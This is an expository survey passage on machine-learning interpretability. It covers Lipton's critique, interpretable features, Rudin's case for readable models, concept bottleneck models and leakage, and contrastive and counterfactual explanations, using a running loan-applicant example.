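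A single pixel, unlike a blood-pressure reading, means little on its own. Researchers studying "semantic match", the fit between a model's features and human concepts, dispute that pixels are meaningful at all. Lipton later raised the problem himself in *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, 2023 lecture slides in which he and Chai ask what a feature of an image is. It could be a particular pixel location, or that location in one particular image, and a model uses all the pixels every time.

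Lipton's definition of decomposability requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A deep network with plain inputs meets only the requirement for inputs, because its hidden layers are still full of learned features. Choosing it over an engineered linear model therefore doesn't really exchange algorithmic transparency for decomposability.

Whether linear models need such features also depends on the task. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2018 credit-risk contest as a case where a simple model can match a complex one. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls for using interpretable models in such settings instead of explaining opaque ones. Even without strange features, simple models can become hard to read as developers improve them. *Explainable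 AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post about a workshop talk, notes that additive models, which sum a separate effect for each feature, become less interpretable as developers add interactions between features.

An important part of Lipton's objection still holds. Nobody can judge a model's readability from its type alone, because a linear formula is only as clear as its features.

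### A weight that changes sign

Even a feature that is easy to understand can mislead. Lipton notes that a linear model may link flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Some invented counts show how this happens.

| Caught flu | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
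| Young people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people catch flu half as often as unvaccinated people. In the whole population, vaccinated people catch it more often, because most of them are old and old people are at greater risk. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose a health service fits the bank's kind of model to these 2,000 people. If vaccination is the only feature, its weight is +0.17, which means vaccinated people have about 18% higher odds of flu. If the service adds a yes/no column for old age, the weight for vaccination becomes about −0.8, which means 55% lower odds.

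Each weight correctly describes its own model, and the first model gives the best available prediction for someone whose age the service doesn't know. But a person deciding whether to get vaccinated would draw the wrong conclusion from its weight, even though she understands what "vaccinated" means. The weight of 0.2 on Ines's region has the same weakness, because it might shrink or turn negative if the bank added local unemployment to its model, without any change in Ines or in the north.

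Adding more features doesn't reliably give a model's weights a causal meaning, because the data alone can't show which set of features would do so. Lipton (2017) therefore says in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that whether a linear model is interpretable depends on what the word means. The model is interpretable if that means simple, but "decidedly not" if it means explaining how the world produces the outcome. He says the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker.

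### Explanations that please their readers

Lipton warns most sharply about post-hoc explanations that developers optimise to satisfy users. In one of his examples, a second model explains the first model's actions by imitating explanations from human players. Jacovi and Goldberg later described a similar system. Sarkar (2024) makes the same objection to language models in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*.

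The deception can be unintentional. Suppose Ines's bank tries several versions of its refusal letter and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. Applicants accept "credit-card balance" but get angry about "region", so after a few rounds the letters no longer mention region, even though the model still uses it. Lipton compares this with college admissions, where researchers and journalists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often hides racial or gender discrimination.

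On Lipton's account, plausible but unfaithful explanations can arise because developers choose the ones people approve of. In the 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he goes further and accuses the literature of having "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer. Lipton and Chai see a similar fault in the case for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had reported that SHAP's scores agreed with people's own explanations better than other methods' scores did, and Lipton and Chai's slides list this as confirmation bias.

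Lipton's warning doesn't apply to every post-hoc method. LIME fits its simple model to match the classifier's outputs, not to win anyone's approval. But a company can run several methods and publish the explanation its customers like best.

### Krishnan's case against asking for interpretability

Lipton complained in 2017 that researchers kept saying doctors "won't accept" an opaque model, though few had asked doctors what they wanted. Some demands might also be impossible to meet. If people insist that a lender understand what a loan is, no explanation method can make a model that only learned correlations meet that demand.

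The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion than Lipton in "Against Interpretability" (2020). According to Andrea Pedeferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report* (Volume 6, February 2022), she argues that interpretability is neither intuitively clear nor easy to implement. In her view, people mostly want it as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy, so they should pursue those goals directly, with whatever tools work. Her argument implies that researchers could often stop asking for interpretability, whereas Lipton asks them to say which kind they mean.

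Ines's bank, for example, could check whether its model treats northerners differently without explaining any individual prediction. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in region and compare the scores.

Others have reached similar views. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) describes a growing recognition that explanations do too little to serve people's aims, such as challenging a decision, and cites scholars who think explanations can distract from checking how well a system performs. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical models as a problem only insofar as it interferes with making sure a model works beyond its original data or with helping clinicians and machines decide well together.

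The pneumonia model is a difficult case for Krishnan. Its test scores would not have revealed the fault, because asthma patients in the records did die less often. To find the fault by direct experiment, a hospital would first have to suspect asthma and then give some of those patients less care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could report the problem at once. The bank's paired applications are limited in the same way, since they reveal unfair treatment only for characteristics that someone thought to vary. If the bank had recorded Ines's balance wrongly, fairness statistics across thousands of applicants would not help her find the mistake.

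Krishnan's proposal therefore works best when people can state and measure the goal in advance.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for interpretability to incompleteness in how people have formulated a problem. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can estimate how unsure they are about a missile's position, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail or write down everything that "fair" means. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations when mistakes have minor consequences, as with ad servers, or when long use has shown that a system works, as with aircraft collision avoidance.

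Doshi-Velez and Kim agree with Lipton that researchers had no consensus on what interpretability is. Some researchers called a system interpretable because people found it useful, while others declared a whole class of models interpretable and tried to improve accuracy within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". They concentrate on how to test it and propose three levels of evaluation.

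| Level | Who does what | How the bank might use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task | Check whether explanations help loan officers catch more errors |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, do a simpler task | Ask people to predict the model's output, or to say what change would reverse it |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody; a formal measure stands in for people | Count the features in each explanation |

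The first level gives the most direct evidence but requires the most resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare computer-generated explanations with ones written by people, since a computer-generated explanation might help and still be worse than a colleague's. The third level requires few resources, but they consider it most appropriate once experiments with human subjects have shown that the formal measure corresponds to what people understand. A five-feature explanation isn't better than a ten-feature one if its five features are standardised logarithms.

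The scheme also offers a way to test Lipton's claim about raw inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These can be raw features or derived ones that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. A hospital could give some doctors the hourly heart rates and others the day's highest rate, and see which group predicts the model's output better. The result might well depend on the doctors' experience and how much time they have, both of which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as factors to study.

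*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a later blog post, says that anyone proposing a new method should name a task it improves and also describe how they expect people to use the explanation, so that others can judge whether it could help.

### Later replies

Some researchers think the different meanings have more in common than Lipton allowed. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, proposes causality as the common subject. That fits the examples of the flu and the asthma patients, where the problem is reading an association as a cause. It is harder to see how causality covers simulatability, because whether Ines can work through a calculation by hand doesn't depend on what causes default.

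*Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, much as an average summarises a list of incomes. An average is useful once people know which question it answers. The paper suggests that researchers should therefore say which human question each explanation answers. This is close to what Lipton asked for, and it doesn't require interpretability to have a single meaning.

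Lipton has become more sceptical. Lipton and Chai call interpretability a "waste-basket taxon", biologists' term for a group of whatever fits nowhere else. They argue that the only thing anyone can say about a model at a single input is its output. Any further explanation has to describe how the model behaves on other inputs, and somebody has to choose which ones. They also argue that interpretation in science depends on a theory of what the data measure and how people collected them, so nobody can simply add it to a finished model.

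The demand for definitions and tests has had limited effect on research. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. The percentages are approximate because the researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched theirs on 88% of a sample of 25, but such errors are too small to explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

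One defence is that working methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning's improving predictions were a clear signal of progress, and that explanation research has no equivalent. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* suggests that the best techniques tend to be those that developers can use to improve a model directly, which could serve as such a signal. That would help developers, but a better model could still leave end users with explanations they can't use.

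Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters had found them at least moderately helpful. But 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users.

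## The view that models should be built from features people understand

Zytek and colleagues think trouble explaining results to end users often starts before anyone picks an explanation method. If models are only as interpretable as their features, a bank that wants Ines to understand its decision should examine its model's features before it turns to Shapley values.

### Screeners and security analysts

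Much of the evidence comes from child welfare. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model is a lasso regression, a linear model whose training pushes many weights to exactly zero. It uses 461 features, such as the parents' ages and earlier referrals, to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. Teams of screeners spend five to ten minutes on a referral before deciding whether to investigate. They use much of that time to pick out facts that raise or lower the risk and weigh them against each other.

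A list of feature contributions fits that way of working, and the team judged it the most useful of the five displays they built. But most of the screeners' confusion and distrust of the lists came from the features, not from the type of model or explanation. For example, they could not see why food aid should have anything to do with the risk of abuse. The missing birth dates that puzzled one screener may have lowered the score because caseworkers probably record more details about families they have dealt with often, so a blank could indicate a family with little history. This is only a guess, and a screener with a few minutes per case can't check it.

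Zytek and colleagues suggest giving the screeners fewer, broader features, such as one total for referrals about physical, sexual and emotional abuse. The security analysts who preferred raw logs needed more detail than their model's summary features gave. They were hunting malware that tries one generated web address after another until it reaches its controller, and the summary features left those addresses out. Heart-surgery clinicians also found some averages less useful than the original signal.

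### What makes a feature interpretable

The phrase "interpretable feature" is as vague as "interpretable model". Zytek and colleagues searched 19 conferences and journals from 2015 onwards and found 106 machine-learning papers that used the phrase or an equivalent. In 49 of them, researchers claimed to produce such features. Only 30 papers gave even a brief definition, and one measured interpretability with users. The 35 participants in that study read a feature's definition and formula, then calculated its value for new cases. A feature such as "number of parents with a missing birth date" would do very well on this test because it is easy to calculate, even if users couldn't see why it mattered.

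Zytek and colleagues replace the single word with a list of properties. These concern what a user can do with a feature:

- Readable: the user can tell what it refers to. "Mother is missing date of birth" is readable, but "M_miss_DOB" is not.
- Human-worded: its wording is the one most natural to the user. Screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE".
- Understandable: it refers to something real that the user can reason about, such as age. The logarithm of humidity may not qualify.
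- Meaningful: the user has reason to believe it is related to the outcome.
- Trackable: the user can trace it to the raw data, and can tell a recorded value from one that a program filled in.
- Simulatable: the user could recalculate it from the raw data. (Lipton used the same word for whole models.)

Developers care more about whether a feature is predictive and model-ready. Zytek and colleagues define "predictive" as correlated with the outcome. This definition leaves out suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being correlated with the outcome.

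An imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed from normalised data illustrates the scheme. Its features include "quality", a number calculated from other features, and "x12", an engineered quantity without a name.

| Feature | Readable | Human-worded | Understandable | Meaningful | Predictive | Model-ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
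| Horsepower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Normalised horsepower | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour is blue | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| x12 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Horsepower and its normalised version carry the same information, so a developer can compute with one and display the other. A developer cannot do this with x12. Colour has the opposite problem, because everyone understands it but it does not help predict speed.

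Users can't tell where "quality" came from, though it otherwise looks like an ideal feature. In a companion table, Zytek and colleagues list a version of it as neither trackable nor simulatable. "Total miles travelled per year" is both, while "yearly miles travelled" is only trackable because it could be a total, an average or a trend. A driver might accept "quality" as a reason and have no way to discover that the figure behind it was wrong.

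### Turning features back

Developers have standard methods for converting features into a form a model can use. Zytek and colleagues want them to take equal care when converting features back into a form users understand. Some of these conversions lose no information, as when the bank prints $6,250 in place of Ines's standardised log balance.

Other conversions simplify features, and Zytek and colleagues try several on a public dataset about forest cover. They replace equal-width elevation bands, such as "2,525m–3,192m", with ecological zones like "subalpine", and combine three measures of shade at different hours into one "light level".

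Merging features can hide what the model did. Suppose, with invented weights, that the child-welfare model adds 0.3 for each physical-abuse referral and 0.1 for each emotional-abuse referral. A family with three physical-abuse referrals gets +0.9, and a family with three emotional-abuse referrals gets +0.3. A display that merged the two features would show "three referrals" for both families, and users couldn't see why one family's referrals counted three times as much.

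Zytek and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give a worse example. The developer of a model that predicts reoffending could put race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", and people reading the explanation would not see the effect of race. An explanation that departs from the model-ready features can be less faithful to the model, even if the developer means well.

### Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation

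A bank can avoid that risk by training its model on features people understand and keeping the formula short enough to show. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should do this for decisions such as parole and bail, rather than build an opaque model and explain it afterwards.

One of Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanations is that a simple model can closely imitate a complex one while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores vary with age in a way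 that a linear model can't fit, the linear model might use race, which is correlated with age in the data, to compensate. COMPAS might still be unfair, but the linear model can't establish which features COMPAS uses.

COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, working from records in Broward County, Florida, produced a model with similar error rates that fits in four lines:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
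2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

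Readable rules can still be unfair. The first rule treats young men differently from young women, but a defence lawyer can read it and could challenge it in court. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, independently of each other, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, so she knows to consider it separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

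Rudin argues that such a simple model can do so well because data are finite, so many different models may fit them almost equally well. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model, though this is a theory and doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem. Models in the set can also disagree about individuals, so the bank might find two readable, equally accurate models, only one of which would have approved Ines.

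### How the asthma pattern came to light

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is the most famous argument for readable models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain how researchers found the problem. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

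A less accurate method that learned if-then rules produced the rule "has asthma, therefore lower risk". The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair that error, but they were more worried about errors they couldn't see, such as one that would arise if pregnant women had also survived more often because of aggressive treatment. So they decided to use logistic regression.

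"Asthma" was as readable in the neural networks' list of features as it was in the rule. The problem came to light because the rule put that feature in a formula people could also read. The case therefore supports Rudin more directly than it supports Zytek and colleagues, although a readable formula would not have helped if the feature had been called x12.

Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with an additive model that can also include pairs of features:

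log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The bank's model multiplies each feature by a single weight. In the new model, each fⱼ is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can look at, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map for two features together. It repeated the asthma error and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care.

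An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it. But the records can't show how much risk these patients would have faced without the extra care, so someone with medical knowledge has to estimate it.

The curve for heart rate revealed something odd in the data. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. Although the name "heart rate" is clear, any doctor would have misread this feature without seeing the curve.

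### Concept bottleneck models

An X-ray has no readable columns to start from. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that has to produce some on the way to its answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in the knee:

1. Take X-rays that radiologists have labeled with a severity grade and with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.
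2. Train a network, g, to predict the ten concepts from the X-ray.
3. Train a smaller network, f, to predict the grade from those ten values alone.
4. For a new X-ray, run g and then f, and show the radiologist the ten values along with the grade.
5. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she corrects that value, and f recalculates the grade.

In the last step, she can check a claim such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis" by changing the value and looking at the new prediction. The result shows how the model responds to the change, but not how the patient's arthritis would. For example, swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling would then improve the prediction, but treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

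Developers can train the two networks separately ("independent"), or train g first and then fit f to its predictions ("sequential"). They can also train both together ("joint") by minimising

(error in the grade) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

A small λ lets the concepts drift from their labels if that improves the grade.

Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network on the knees and on photographs of 200 bird species labeled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee figure is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3, and the bird figure is the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

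| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Correcting just two concepts per knee reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the researchers simulated the radiologist's corrections by copying in the recorded concept labels. For the birds, they also assumed that the expert never misidentifies an attribute.

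Later experiments suggest that the benefit of correcting a model's concepts depends greatly on which ones a person corrects. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a good choice of concepts can cut the error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with a written caption, which becomes the input to a text classifier. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on images from the classes that the model most often got wrong. But the experimenters took that concept from the correct class, whereas a user who doesn't already know the class would have to find a useful concept in the picture.

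### Leakage

In one of Koh and colleagues' knee models, trained jointly with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. The value labeled "bone spur" apparently also represented something else. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They gave a model the task of telling odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The correct value of both concepts was then always "no", so the final step should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

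The model passes on probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A nine may look a little more like a four than a one does, and the "is a four" score reflects such differences. The final step can learn from these differences, even though the network that produced the scores was never trained on the odd/even task.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a quantity:

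leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the outcome, c are the yes/no concepts, and ĉ are their probability scores. H measures the uncertainty that remains about y, so leakage is the extra uncertainty that the scores remove. In the digit test, the correct yes/no values leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. Predictions from the scores were right 69% of the time, so the scores removed at least a tenth of a bit.

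An explanation built on such scores can mislead even if every concept is accurate. Suppose Ines's bank used a network with a concept called "steady employment", and its score also carried information about her region. The letter could name employment as the reason, and she might send in ten years of payslips without changing what had counted against her. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example in which a score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, although tremors themselves are only weakly related to the disease in the data.

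The obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough, because a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image. The restriction also lowers accuracy. In tests described in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), yes/no models leaked little but started far less accurate than models trained with a penalty on excess information, and they improved slowly when a user corrected only a few concepts.

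*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that not all leakage is a fault. Real concept lists are usually incomplete. A model without the concept "scales", for example, can recognise reptiles well only if the missing information gets through some other way. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and it proposes training models to predict well when a person has corrected every concept. It also objects, much as Lipton did, that critics call leaky models "uninterpretable" without defining the word.

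His defence works better for a radiologist who wants to correct a model than for an applicant who wants to know why a model refused her. He grants that a user can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but says the same is true of any model whose list of concepts is incomplete. The two cases seem different, though. If a model passes only yes/no concepts to its final step and "scales" isn't on its list, it will recognise fewer reptiles, but the list still contains everything the final step received.

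Leakage does not always bring the promised benefit either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on artificial pictures of robots, with foot shape missing from the list of concepts. Three designs pass on extra information from the image, which could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but none of them beat an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. One encoded foot shape so clearly that a separate program could recover it with 99% accuracy for unfamiliar feet, but the model itself made little use of that information.

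A developer can test for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the outcome, then tries to predict the outcome from only the least relevant ones. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the outcome better than their true values do, information has leaked. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also deliberately feeds the model wrong concepts. A model that relies on its concepts should then perform much worse.

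### The cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues' results suggest that, for tabular data, building models from features people understand reduces predictive performance slightly or not at all. The results are AUC scores for predicting death from pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
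| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The random forest and the boosted trees each combine many decision trees, and neither is readable. They did no better than the additive model on pneumonia, though the boosted trees did slightly better on readmission. But the additive model for readmission has more than 4,000 terms, which makes it much more complex than Rudin's four lines. Caruana and colleagues make it manageable by sorting the terms for each patient and showing those that count most.

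The pneumonia study also measured how much performance a model lost when its features were made more familiar to experts. Doctors had divided measurements into ranges that made clinical sense (for age, 18–39, 40–54 and so on), and the logistic regression used those ranges. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The gap between the two models was 0.014, so most of it probably came from the doctors' ranges and not from the logistic regression's simpler formula.

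Rudin goes further and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and then correcting the data made a bigger difference. These comparisons all date from 2018 or earlier, so they show that readable models could match the best opaque ones of their time. Newer opaque methods for tabular data may again be more accurate than readable ones.

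This is harder with images. Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images (such as this bird's throat with a typical sparrow's throat) and were roughly as accurate as the networks they came from. The user sees the two throats but has to work out what makes them similar. For models that use named concepts, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which concepts are listed. Koh and colleagues' knee model lost no accuracy, and its ten concepts are the ones radiologists use to assign the grade. Of the three bird models, the joint one had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two were about 6.5 points higher.

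Researchers can now have other AI models propose and label the concepts, so people don't have to annotate them, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. In *Measuring What Matters*, correcting concepts from automatically generated lists sometimes made predictions worse. Some of the missing information may be in patterns that people can't perceive, which a longer list of familiar words would not recover.

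Test scores can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using features people understand, because some other features raise the score but work only in the test data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and then switched the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models about 48% to 50%. Similarly, removing words like "Posting" from Ribeiro and colleagues' atheism classifier lowered its test score but improved its results on outside web pages. That classifier's features were words a person could read. To remove features from a large language model, a developer would first have to find out what its learned features represent.

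## The view that an explanation should answer a person's question

Ines can read all three features in her bank's model once the bank prints them in dollars and plain words. She may still not learn what she wanted to know, because the bank would give her the same list whatever she asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller argues that AI researchers had mostly followed their own intuitions about good explanations, and that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

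### What people want to know

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. He calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil", terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton (a different Lipton from the computer scientist). People often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of turning on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since heat would be a reason to do either.

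A foil makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods from pictures. If someone asks why it called an animal a fly and not a bee, the program can skip the six legs and five eyes, which flies and bees share in his simplified table. It only needs to mention that this animal has no stinger and has two wings instead of four.

Many causes may still remain, and people then pick one or two, partly by how abnormal they are. After a house fire, they mention the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. By that standard, Ines's card balance, which is 1.4 standard deviations above average on the bank's scale, is a better reason than her income, which is only half a standard deviation below.

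Miller also finds that people prefer causes to probabilities, and that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause for the generalisation itself. If the bank told Ines that northerners default more often, she would want to know why. If the bank doesn't know, Miller's advice is hard to follow honestly, because a plausible cause is easy to make up.

People explain things in conversation and adjust to what they think the listener knows. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, interviewed nine students who each explained the board game Quarto to another person. Beforehand, the explainers had only vague ideas about their listeners and assumed the listeners would care mostly about the point of the game, such as its strategy. As they talked, the explainers' beliefs became firmer,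 and they came to think the listeners also wanted to know about the pieces and rules. They often stopped even though they thought the listener still had gaps in understanding. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the interviews covered the explainers' beliefs rather than the listeners' actual understanding.

### Why me, and why now?

Suppose Ines's neighbour applied to the same bank this week and got a loan. Ines also remembers that the bank approved her for a similar loan last year. The bank's original three-feature model gives these results:

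| | Ines now | Her neighbour | Ines last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | $41,000 | $63,000 | $41,000 |
| Card balance | $6,250 | $6,250 | $1,340 |
| Region | North | North | North |
| Predicted risk of default | 33% | 18% | 20% |

If she asks "why me and not my neighbour?", the answer is income. They owe the same amount and live in the same region, so only income can explain the difference. If she asks "why now and not last year?", the answer is her card balance, the only thing that has changed. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that separates questions comparing two objects from questions comparing one object at two times.

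The bank's attribution list is the same in both cases: card balance 0.7, income 0.4, region 0.2. Card balance, the top feature, is irrelevant to the question about the neighbour. The list is correct, but it mostly compares Ines with a borrower who has an average income and an average log balance, whom she didn't ask about. A developer could answer her first question by using the neighbour as the reference, which would give income 0.8 and everything else zero.

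To do that, the bank has to know which comparison she has in mind, but it sends the refusal letter before she has asked anything. Miller suggests that a system could ask for the foil, or infer it from what a person would find abnormal. A team that includes Gajos, a computer scientist at Harvard, tries a version of the second idea. Their system predicts the choice a person would probably make on the same task, then explains how the AI's choice differs from it.

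### Mechanism and gist

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation, though people often use one word for both. He defines an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation as an account that relates the output to the user's goals and the system's purpose. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

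He applies this to a model that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. An explanation would give the model's coefficients and show that putting the applicant's values into the equation gives a result below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant has no rental history. Without knowing any machine learning, the landlord can see why that looks risky and the applicant can see what to do about it.

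The distinction is based on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people store what they read in several forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the detail, such as "33%", while the gist is the rough meaning, such as "too risky for this bank". A gist can be a simple category ("some" or "none") or an ordering ("more" or "less"). People prefer to make decisions using the least precise form that still distinguishes their options.

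The theory also holds that people take in the gist and the details in parallel, so they don't derive the gist from the details. If that is right, a longer or more exact list of contributions would not necessarily help Ines understand what her refusal means.

According to research Broniatowski cites, experts working in their own fields rely on gist more than novices do. In one of his examples, a classifier for malicious online behaviour has a precision of 1.000, meaning that every account it flagged was malicious. A student might choose it for the perfect score, whereas an experienced modeller would think "too good to be true" and look for a mistake. People also differ in how comfortable they are with numbers and how much they enjoy working through details, so Broniatowski wants developers to adapt the output to its readers.

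A gist can leave out something important, though. Broniatowski describes a model that puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5–10% and recommends against antibiotics. His interpretation first calls the chance that antibiotics would help "virtually nil", then says an expert doctor might still prescribe them because "it's better to be safe than sorry". The same number is thus compatible with two opposite gists, and choosing between them depends on how one weighs a missed infection against side effects and antibiotic resistance. A patient who heard only "virtually nil" would not know there was a choice to make. It seems safer to give the number along with the gist.

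### Counterfactual explanations

The main technical response to this is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), during a dispute over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation. They argued that the law creates no legally binding right of that kind. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they thought a company could do this without describing the inside of its model, which may contain millions of variables and trade secrets.

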